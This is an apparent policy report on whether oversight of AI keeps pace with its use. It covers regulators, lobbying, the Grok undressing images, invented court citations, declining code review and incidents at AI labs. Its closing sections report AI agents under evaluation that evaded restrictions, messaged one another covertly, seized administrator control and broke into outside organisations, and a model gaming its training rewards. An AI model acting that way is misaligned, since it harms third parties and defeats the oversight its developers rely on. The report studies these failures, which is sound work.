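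By late November the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked both companies for further details, including how many incidents had occurred and whether they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In an open letter, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is already building secure environments where it can test models itself.

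In the United States, the FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the inquiry had been under way for months. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that it also covers METR, the non-profit evaluator. In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

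The FTC confirmed the inquiry without saying whether it had found any violation, and an answer may take a long time. It opened an earlier investigation of OpenAI in July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's launch, and had published no findings two years later. The agency can still learn a lot from such an inquiry, because companies must preserve and search their records. But the results usually stay confidential unless the agency brings a case, so other developers and the public may learn nothing from them.

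### Companies' means to resist

AI companies can also use their growing income to influence the rules. OpenAI's spending on lobbying the US federal government grew more than tenfold, from about $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about eightfold between late 2023 and late 2025, so by this rough measure, OpenAI's lobbying grew somewhat faster than the use of ChatGPT.

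Leading the Future, a group funded by technology investors and executives, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Technology companies also objected to the Act itself. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million in the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 to $1 million in the version agreed with the governor in December. Other pressures also affected the outcome, so it is hard to measure how much the industry influenced it.

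The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million in 2023, and employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists. That is more than 20 times the staff of the AI safety unit, although the lobbyists deal with every kind of digital policy. The EU has since delayed important parts of the AI Act, partly because of worries about competitiveness. The Trump administration has added to the difficulty by objecting to European fines on American technology companies.

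Money doesn't always prevail, because more voters have an opinion about a product when many people use it. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly, according to voter surveys, because of concerns about AI and data centres. The report also says European officials hope the result will make an international agreement easier.

### The Grok image affair

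Officials can act within days when a harm is public and plainly illegal. In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to edit photographs with Grok. Many asked it to remove or replace the clothing of real women, and some did the same with pictures of children. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced in the 11 days to 8 January 2026. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children.

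On 2 January the Indian government ordered X to act within 72 hours, and French ministers reported the matter to prosecutors. The European Commission told X on 8 January to preserve its documents about Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot on 10 and 11 January, and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. On 26 January the Commission opened formal proceedings under the DSA, which it could do directly because X had been above the 45 million-user threshold since 2023.

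The main restriction came about two weeks after the surge began. That is very fast for government action, but by then Grok had probably produced millions of such images, and victims could not retrieve copies that others had saved. The restrictions were also incomplete, since Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from most of their test requests later that month.

The technology publication 404 Media had already reported in May 2025 that users were asking Grok to undress women on X, and that it often produced pictures of them in underwear. A strong official response came more than seven months after that first public report, and only after a large increase in volume. Wide use helped here mainly by making a known fault too visible to ignore.

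The affair was an unusually easy case for regulators. They could see the images on X without access to xAI's records, many countries already had laws against intimate images made without consent, and almost nobody disputed that the behaviour was wrong.

### Invented citations in court

Courts are a rare setting where someone has both the skill and a strong incentive to check an AI system's output. Language models sometimes invent legal cases, with plausible names and quotations. In the best-known early example, Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief on 1 March 2023 that cited several invented cases. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases. The judge eventually fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

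Opponents in a lawsuit are likely to detect invented cases in each other's filings. Exposing one damages the other side's credibility, and checking whether a cited case exists takes a few minutes and usually gives a clear answer. Each contested lawsuit also brings its own opponent, so the number of people checking grows with the number of filings. The review exponent should therefore be close to 1, even if no regulator hires more staff.

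Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material from AI. It held about 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 1,200 by April 2026, about two-thirds of them from the United States. Many involved people without lawyers, who may not know to verify a chatbot's citations.

Like the rise in recorded AI incidents, this tenfold rise may reflect wider use and closer checking rather than less reliable models. The database doesn't record how many filings were written with AI, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. It also omits cases where nobody noticed the fabrication, a lawyer quietly corrected it, or the parties settled before the court commented. A false citation may reach the judge unchecked if the case is uncontested or the opponent has no lawyer.

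Judges do not always catch AI errors. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings containing errors such as false quotations, after lawyers in the cases pointed them out. Both judges later said that staff had used AI tools to help draft the rulings. A subtly wrong summary of a real case is also harder to detect than a citation to a case that does not exist, because the opposing side has to read the case to find the error.

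Quick detection hasn't stopped the fault from recurring either. The court corrects one filing and may punish the lawyer, but the model's developer usually isn't a party and may never hear of it. The next user then has to discover the same weakness. After the April 2025 GPT-4o update, by contrast, complaints reached a company that could fix the behaviour for everyone.

### What business customers check

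Businesses have their own reasons to examine AI systems. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot misinformed him about a refund, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The EU AI Act also gives companies that build products on another developer's model the right to complain to the AI Office. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint could lead the office to open an inquiry.

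Before buying an AI product, a large company normally reviews the product and its seller, a process called due diligence. The security team sends a questionnaire about encryption, access controls and how the seller handles breaches. Privacy staff ask where and for how long the seller stores data, and whether it trains models on customers' conversations. Lawyers negotiate who pays, and up to what limit, if the product infringes copyright or leaks data.

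Sellers answer many of these questions with certificates. A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls over security and related matters, such as confidentiality and privacy. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including whether it has assigned responsibilities and assesses risks. Neither certifies that a model tells the truth or follows instructions, so an AI company could honestly pass both reviews while its model had a serious behavioural fault.

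Such checks also do not accumulate as the number of customers grows. If 10,000 customers read the same SOC 2 report, they all rely on one examination. Yet each may reasonably believe that so many other buyers would have found any serious problem.

Some customers examine how a model behaves. Many run a trial on their own documents and measure how often the answers are correct. In guidance issued in 2011, American bank supervisors told banks to validate the models they buy as well as those they build. A bank may therefore test a loan-decision model for accuracy and bias. These tests concern the customer's own task, and a model that performs well on insurance claims could still behave badly when it has access to a company's servers.

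US government guidance from December 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. But to check this, agencies can rely largely on the seller's documents, such as model cards and usage policies, and a way for users to report problems.

Customers almost never examine a model's aims, meaning what it would try to achieve if it had the opportunity. To do so, they would have to test how it behaves when it seems to be unobserved, or study its internal workings, and few have the expertise or access. At most they read the developer's own safety report. Customer demand therefore gives developers a strong reason to fix leaks and frequent errors, but a weaker one to look for faults that rarely affect ordinary work.

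### Surveys of business oversight

After a business buys an AI tool, its employees decide how much of the output to check. In a McKinsey survey of 1,491 people in July 2024, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees reviewed all AI-generated content before use. A similar share said employees checked 20% or less. These answers describe what managers believe, and the survey did not measure how careful the reviews were.

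Employees' answers are less reassuring. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Among those who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. This is compatible with McKinsey's result, because someone who usually checks AI output may still have sometimes used it unchecked.

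Control of agents appears to be weaker still. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in August and September 2025, and about one in five judged their own company's model for governing autonomous agents to be mature. About 23% said their companies were already using agents at least moderately, and 74% expected to do so within two years. If they are right, the number of companies with mature models would have to more than triple to grow as fast as the use of agents.

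Some evidence suggests that oversight increases with adoption. McKinsey found that organisations were working to reduce an average of two AI risks in 2022 and four in 2025, while the share using AI rose from about half to 88%. In the 2025 survey of 1,993 people, 65% of the most successful adopters had defined when a person must validate a model's output, compared with 23% of the others. But only about 6% of respondents were in the successful group, and well-managed companies may be better at both adopting AI and overseeing it.

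None of these surveys measures scrutiny per action, which can fall even at a company that has a review policy. To estimate the review exponent, a survey would have to follow the same companies over several years and record the volume of AI output and the hours spent reviewing it.

### Insurers

Insurers have a financial reason to find out how AI systems behave, since they pay when something goes wrong, and a few have begun to do so. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Armilla first assesses the model and estimates how likely its performance is to deteriorate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, offers insurance for agents that have passed tests against its own standard. The assessments for these policies test behaviour more directly than most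 purchasing checks do, but such policies are still a small part of the market.

Many established insurers have moved to exclude AI risks from their coverage. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. In January 2026, standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies became available in the United States.

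One concern for insurers is that a widely used model could cause thousands of similar losses at once. Premiums from unaffected customers can usually cover one very large claim, but not if a single faulty update affects every customer. The more businesses depend on one model, the harder that risk is to insure. An insurer that excludes the risk from its policies no longer needs to examine the model.

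## Code review when AI writes most of the code

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the main version. Platforms such as GitHub record the date of each request, who approved it and their comments. Researchers can therefore measure how much code was submitted and how much review it got over the same months, which they can rarely do for chatbots. AI now writes most of the code at some companies, so these records also show how review changes when volume rises quickly.

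### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked each engineer to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. It gave the researchers its internal records but took no part in the analysis.

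The company roughly met its target. The average active developer opened about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. With more developers active as well, the total grew 3.1-fold. The share of pull requests carrying the company's label for AI-written work rose from almost zero to about 90% over the same period. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

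| Share of pull requests with | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Almost all of the decline in human review was in reviews with a written comment. The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. Commented review was therefore much like the work of the fixed-size team in the earlier calculation. It increased when more people took part, but each person did no more of it when more work was waiting.

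Better code is unlikely to explain most of the fall in comments. A reviewer may read a change closely, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, so the fall would be harmless if AI-written code gave reviewers less to object to. But He and colleagues also compared changes by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than the others.

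The company also did not speed up its more careful reviews. Before volume surged, 90% of changes with a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first work on them. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Overall delays fell because more changes skipped this kind of review, and late in the period the company began to let some through with only automated review and approval.

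### Calculating the review exponent

The review exponent is the logarithm of the growth factor for review divided by the logarithm of the growth factor for volume. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21% while the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, so the number with a comment grew by a factor of about 1.67. Dividing ln 1.67 by ln 3.1 gives an exponent of about 0.45. The same method gives 0.36 for the number of reviewers and 0.76 for pull requests with any human review. This report calculated these exponents because He and colleagues do not.

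The calculation assumes that the volume and review figures start from the same date, which is certain for only some of them. He and colleagues measured the growth in volume from January to April 2025. The number of reviewers probably has the same baseline, because dividing 3.1 by 1.5 gives the doubled load they report. They do not date the starting shares in the table, and their records go back to January 2024. If the shares date from then and volume grew fourfold over the longer period, the exponents would be about 0.55 for commented reviews and 0.81 for any human review. But the commented share of merged pull requests had peaked at about 48% before the June 2025 target, and using that peak as the starting share gives an exponent of only 0.27. The 0.45 is therefore best treated as the middle of a wide range.

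Counting pull requests also understates the growth in code. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and lines changed per developer rose faster than requests did. Total lines changed grew about 3.6 times, and measuring volume this way lowers the exponent for commented reviews to about 0.40.

Suppose only a reviewer who reads closely enough to comment can catch a certain recurring fault. With an exponent of 0.45 and 3.1 times the volume, the company would discover the fault about 40% sooner than before, but after nearly twice as many occurrences. If volume rose another tenfold and the exponent stayed the same, the share of changes with a written human comment would fall from 21% to about 6%.

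The exponent could change, because it partly reflects the company's choices. The company chose automation, but it could have asked more people to review or slowed the writing of code until reviewers caught up. He and colleagues describe the company as an unusually favourable place for AI tools, with generous budgets and many new projects, so code volume has probably grown more slowly elsewhere.

### What happened to quality

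He and colleagues found no sign that software quality collapsed. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly across the company. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within a week of merging an AI-labelled change than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, with no clear increase in time spent correcting mistakes.

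Among changes by the same developer in the same month, AI-labelled ones were as likely as others to receive a human review, and they took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. This is good evidence that reviewers were not treating AI-written changes more leniently. But this comparison can't detect a decline in review that affected all changes in a given month. By the end, nine in ten pull requests were AI-written, so most of the fall in review from 89% to 68% was in AI-written code.

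The quality measures have a similar weakness. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, so if fewer people read the code closely, more faults could go unnoticed while the rate stays steady. The rate is also a share of a growing total, so the number of reverts can rise even when the rate does not. For a developer with typical AI use in April 2026, the number of reverts rose about 1.4 times while total output rose 1.8 times. Neither reverts nor quick fixes would reveal a security hole that no attacker has found yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. He and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

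Evidence from open-source projects somewhat supports this more reassuring view. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests written by agents with 2,275 written by people. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. But agents mainly did repetitive, clearly defined tasks, in which bugs may be less common anyway. The count also misses any bugs that no one had discovered by the time data collection ended in November 2025, at most about a year after the agents' release.

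### Open-source AI projects

A larger set of projects shows a smaller decline in the number of reviews but a similar decline in comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question an AI company's staff about the code they are responsible for. It uses review records from 2,135 public code repositories, belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI, as a rough measure of human attention. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

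Review kept up well with the agents, as measured by the share of merged changes that a person other than the author reviewed. That share was 77% to 78% in early 2024. In June 2026 it was 79% for changes without detected AI use and 71% for those with it. This gap may come from a few busy projects, because it disappears when the average gives more weight to projects with more contributors.

In early 2024, reviewers wrote about 4.0 comments per thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 on changes without detected AI use and 1.4 on changes with it. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's output rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700. Reviewers were still approving most changes, but each change contained more code.

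Comments per line could have fallen for several reasons. Bodkin and colleagues counted generated files and copied libraries as code, and AI tools may use more lines to do the same job. Automated reviewers may also have caught small errors that people used to point out. The similar decline in both groups is not very surprising, because the researchers could identify AI-written changes only from traces such as a tool's signature. They found such traces in 17% of pull requests and regard this as a minimum, so the group without detected AI use must include a good deal of AI-written code.

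Review was weakest for the accounts that produced the most. Bodkin and colleagues classed 42 accounts as "fleet" accounts because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The 40 that were active in the second quarter of 2026 merged an average of about six changes a day each. People reviewed about half of the changes from fleet accounts in early 2024, but only 22% in the second quarter of 2026. By this report's calculation, these accounts are responsible for almost all of the fall in the overall share of reviewed changes, from 76% to 69%. The decline was much smaller in projects active throughout the study. Bodkin and colleagues did not determine whether the fleet accounts used AI.

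The monthly figures from Bodkin and colleagues allow further estimates of the review exponent, again calculated for this report. The table compares the first quarter of 2024 with the second quarter of 2026 in their data, and includes the earlier results from He and colleagues.

| What is counted | Growth in volume | Growth in review | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: reviewers | 3.1 times | 1.5 times | 0.36 |
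| He and colleagues: changes with a written human comment | 3.1 times | 1.7 times | 0.45 |
| He and colleagues: changes with any human review | 3.1 times | 2.4 times | 0.76 |
| Bodkin and colleagues: reviewed changes, all projects | 2.9 times | 2.6 times | 0.90 |
| Bodkin and colleagues: reviewed changes, 332 projects active throughout | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.07 |
| Bodkin and colleagues: comments against lines of reviewed code, all projects | 4.5 times | 2.0 times | 0.47 |

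The exponents for any human review range from 0.76 to 1.07, while those based on written comments are 0.45 and 0.47. The last two agree so closely partly by chance, since one counts commented changes and the other counts comments per line. The figures for all projects also include many that were new or became active after 2024, and the 332 continuing projects grew too little to show how review would respond to a tenfold increase. Still, the gap between the two kinds of measure appears in both studies. It suggests that review has almost kept pace with volume for faults that anyone would see on opening the change, but has probably fallen well behind for faults that only a close reader would catch.

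### Changes that nobody else reviewed

Other open-source studies report far less review. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, looked at merged pull requests that people had written with an AI agent's help. Nobody except the author and automated accounts had reviewed or commented on 79% of them, compared with about 20% of changes without a known agent in the same projects.

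This difference comes from newcomers, which is unexpected because projects normally give them more attention than established members. Gao and colleagues checked who had written each project's existing code just before its first AI-assisted change. Among AI-assisted changes by people who had written none of it, 87% had no outside review, compared with 60% for people who had written some. Newcomers still got more attention than established members for changes made without agents.

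Gao and colleagues did not investigate why, but they suggest that newcomers may use AI for easy tasks. Alternatively, many of these people may not really have been newcomers. The projects merged their changes after about four hours on average, mostly without anyone else's involvement, which suggests that many of them had permission to merge their own work. Someone who had just started a project or recently taken over most of its development could have written little or none of the code that existed before the first AI-assisted change.

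The results also depend on who counts as an outside reviewer. When an agent opened a pull request under its own account, only 1.7% of the merged changes lacked human feedback. But the agent is then the author, so the person who gave it the task counts as an outside reviewer. If that person opens the request under their own name, their reading of the agent's code does not count. The true amount of checking may therefore differ much less than 79% and 1.7% suggest. Neither figure shows whether a second person reviewed the code independently.

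Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. Most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing for the rest. People often took part by telling an agent what to do next, without giving a separate assessment of the change. The study uses AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. Gao and colleagues took their AI-assisted changes from the same collection, so the two results are not independent.

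*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) gives a less alarming picture by averaging the results of individual projects, so the largest ones don't dominate. Agents' pull requests still received less review than people's, but the gap was narrowing, and review of human changes was stable. Gao and colleagues pooled all pull requests, so a few people who merge hundreds of their own changes could greatly raise the unreviewed share.

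The type of project explains some of the remaining differences. Bodkin and colleagues studied prominent AI organisations, many of which have paid staff and rules about review. The company in He and colleagues' study reviewed 89% of its changes before AI took over writing the code. Many other projects on GitHub have only one active maintainer, who may have nobody to ask for a review. In that case, when an agent multiplies the maintainer's output, nobody else reviews the additional code either.

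### How carefully people review

The number of reviews is a poor measure of how much attention reviewers paid. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, the share they approved rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the effort they put into comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller, and approval of human changes in the same projects fell over the same period.

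The paper interprets this as habituation, where people approve more readily after seeing many acceptable changes. (Users who have to approve an agent's commands all day before they run could form the same habit.) The reviewers may also have learned which tasks an agent does well and assigned it more of those, which would justify their growing trust. The available measures cannot distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, the chance of catching a fault may fall even if people review every change.

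Developers report reviewing code less thoroughly. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and interviewed 24. About 35% of those asked said that at least half the time, they did not review as thoroughly as they wanted. About 47% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said less often. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%.

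Review also depends on the author, who used to be the first person to understand a change. In the survey, 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify something in their own pull requests, compared with 26% who said this happened less. If the author doesn't understand the code and the reviewer approves it quickly, it may be approved without anyone having understood it.

The survey does not suggest that review is simply disappearing. It found no clear change in how often colleagues merged something before a respondent could review it, and 71% said they now paid more attention to a change's design and purpose, which could catch serious mistakes that comments on individual lines would miss. But only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those with strong opinions about code review may have been the most likely to reply.

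### Automated reviewers

Like the automated reading of conversations, automated code review can keep pace with volume if the company pays for the computing. At the company in He and colleagues' paper, the number of changes with automated review grew nearly 14-fold while volume grew 3.1-fold. Whether this makes up for the loss of human review depends on what problems the programs catch.

Suppose a human review with a written comment catches half of all faults of a certain kind, and human and automated reviewers catch them independently. The company's share of commented reviews fell from 39% to 21%, while its share of automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. An automated review would therefore have to catch about 15% of these faults to keep the overall chance of detection the same. That chance has risen for faults that automated reviews catch more often than this, but it has nearly halved for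 faults they never catch.

Published studies do not yet measure these catch rates well in everyday use. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45% of agents' pull requests that had comments only from automated reviewers, and 68% of those that had comments only from people. They conclude that automated reviewers can't replace human ones. But the merge rate is a poor measure of a reviewer, whose job includes stopping bad changes. Projects may also have abandoned some of the requests with only automated comments because no person was interested in them, regardless of the automated review.

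Chowdhury and colleagues also examined the comments on 98 requests that projects had closed without merging after automated review alone. In 60% of these requests, fewer than about a third of the comments concerned serious problems such as crashes, security weaknesses or poor design. The researchers identified serious comments largely by keyword search. They did not check whether the comments were correct, measure how many faults the programs had missed, or apply the same test to human comments. They cite an earlier study in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of automated ones, depending on the tool. Developers who routinely ignore a tool's comments will not benefit from the real faults it finds.

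Newman and colleagues found more enthusiasm among users. Of the developers who answered, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than people who did not. This suggests that the tools have not removed the burden, but it does not show that they add to it, because overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to turn to AI.

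The assumption that human and automated reviewers catch faults independently is also optimistic. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the program reviewing a change often comes from the same provider as the agent that wrote it. A model that misinterprets a rule when writing code may well misinterpret it again when reviewing the code, and so approve the mistake. Companies could test the assumption by planting known faults in pull requests and counting how many each kind of reviewer catches and how many both miss.

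## AI systems at work inside the laboratories

The companies that build AI models are also among their heaviest users. Their staff run agents to write code, carry out experiments and test new models, often using unreleased models. Customers do not see this work, and journalists and security firms cannot try the systems. Internal use therefore helps test the claim that wide deployment exposes faults, because the agents take a very large number of actions but almost everyone who could notice a fault works for the developer.

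### The scale of internal use

Anthropic has said that about 30,000 agents run at a time on one internal platform. If each took an action every ten seconds, they would take about 260 million actions a day. A team that read 10,000 of those actions a day would see about one in 26,000.

Some of this work uses models that are not on sale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an 11-week investigation by METR, which identified three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Employees who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such estimates come from informal polls and interviews and may be far too high, but they suggest heavy use. At OpenAI, only a few staff used the research model that later did most of the damage in the year's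 best-known incident.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's security team concluded in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences and that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional monitoring. Staff were also creating training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards, faster than the company could vet them. Programs flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each one, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in over 10% of the environments it was using.

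Evaluations were monitored less completely. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most, programs reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. As with code review, the volume of work had grown faster than careful checking.

### The breaches of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long faults in internal use can take to surface. In most of them, agents under test got into the computer systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the test. The table gives separate dates for when somebody noticed each incident and when it was disclosed.

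| Developer and affected party | Event | Who noticed, and when | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August | 10 September, to the US government |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July, by searching old transcripts | 27 July to the organisations, 30 July to the public |
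| Anthropic: a fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August, while collecting transcripts for METR | September |
| Google: three companies | May | Irregular, a testing company, told developers in late July | 18 September, after a press report |

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, noticed its breach before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had detected the intrusion itself and analysed it largely with its own AI tools. The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* relays Hugging Face's timeline, in which the agents entered its main systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. Hugging Face therefore took about two days to detect the breach, while OpenAI took about nine.

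On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. Staff investigated, found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and realised on 20 July that this was probably the same incident.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. According to its technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving one another messages on an internal service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and investigators traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that it was not necessary to stop it. After another alarm on 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took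 it offline and made repairs, then resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered.

How long OpenAI took to detect the problem depends on what counts as discovery. It learned about the breach of Hugging Face after nine days, but its staff had seen agents evading their restrictions about eight weeks earlier. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. A program had flagged the behaviour and people had looked at it, but nobody with enough authority had recognised how serious it was. More monitoring of the same kind might only have given the same staff more alarms to judge.

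Anthropic found its first three cases because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began searching on 23 July and had found all three by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, had led to a breach. The earliest cases dated from April and had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

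The quick search was also incomplete. Anthropic later explained that the AI agent it had relied on to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set containing a fourth breach, from January. Staff discovered this in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other agent work. Its programs picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

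It is reassuring that the scan found all four known cases, but four cases are a weak test. A method that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The scan's designers also knew what these four looked like, so it may do worse on other kinds of incidents.

Google's breaches happened during tests run by Irregular, which had also run the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into other systems. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July. Google confirmed its three breaches on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported on them. It had made sure the three companies knew but had not told the public. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no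 need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended and the model had stopped on its own each time. Meta also disclosed a breach linked to Irregular's tests.

Independent evaluators have had to check their own tests too. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking anyone.

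### How long discovery and disclosure took

The developers took about nine days to detect the problem in the Hugging Face case, six to eleven weeks in the Medicare portal case, roughly two to three months in the Google case, 12 to 16 weeks in the earliest of Anthropic's first three cases, and six to eight months in its fourth. By comparison, OpenAI recognised the fault in the April 2025 GPT-4o update in three days.

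Disclosure lags varied just as much. OpenAI went public one day after it connected its agents to Hugging Face, and Anthropic published its first three cases six days after finding them. Google took about seven weeks from Irregular's warning. The government learned of the Medicare incident 12 weeks after it happened, and between ten days and six weeks after OpenAI knew. When the public discovers a fault in a chatbot, the disclosure lag is almost zero, but in internal use the developer usually decides when anyone else finds out, unless a victim or a journalist discovers the problem first.

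Quick disclosure doesn't guarantee an accurate account. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed the systems were simulated. After more analysis, it said in September that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs. It now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless. Outsiders could barely test the original explanation, because Anthropic had withheld most of the transcripts to protect the victims.

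### Whether the comparison is fair

The breaches were rare, unlike the very common GPT-4o fault, and in the simple model a rare fault takes longer to surface even if people are just as likely to notice each occurrence. The laboratories look better when the measure is occurrences before discovery instead of days. Anthropic's first three cases involved six test runs, while a large share of ChatGPT's users had probably used the flattering model before OpenAI withdrew it. But a low count is less reassuring for break-ins than for flattering replies, because a break-in exposes data immediately.

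Faults in publicly released systems are not always found quickly. Harmful private conversations with chatbots took months or years to come to light, and the Heartbleed software bug went unreported for two years. Laboratories can also find faults quickly before release. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training was gaming its rewards, and they had to discard only three days of training to undo it. How quickly a fault is found may depend more on how visible it is than on whether the model has been released.

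The five cases in the table are also linked, so they provide much less evidence than five independent cases would. Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI identify what its agents had done. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, within days of Irregular's warning to Google and other developers. Anthropic found its fourth case while preparing for an outside investigation of the first three. Most of the discoveries therefore seem to go back to a single victim that noticed an intrusion. This supports the view that outside observers matter, but much of the timing depended on Hugging Face's alertness, and some of the lags could have been far longer without it.

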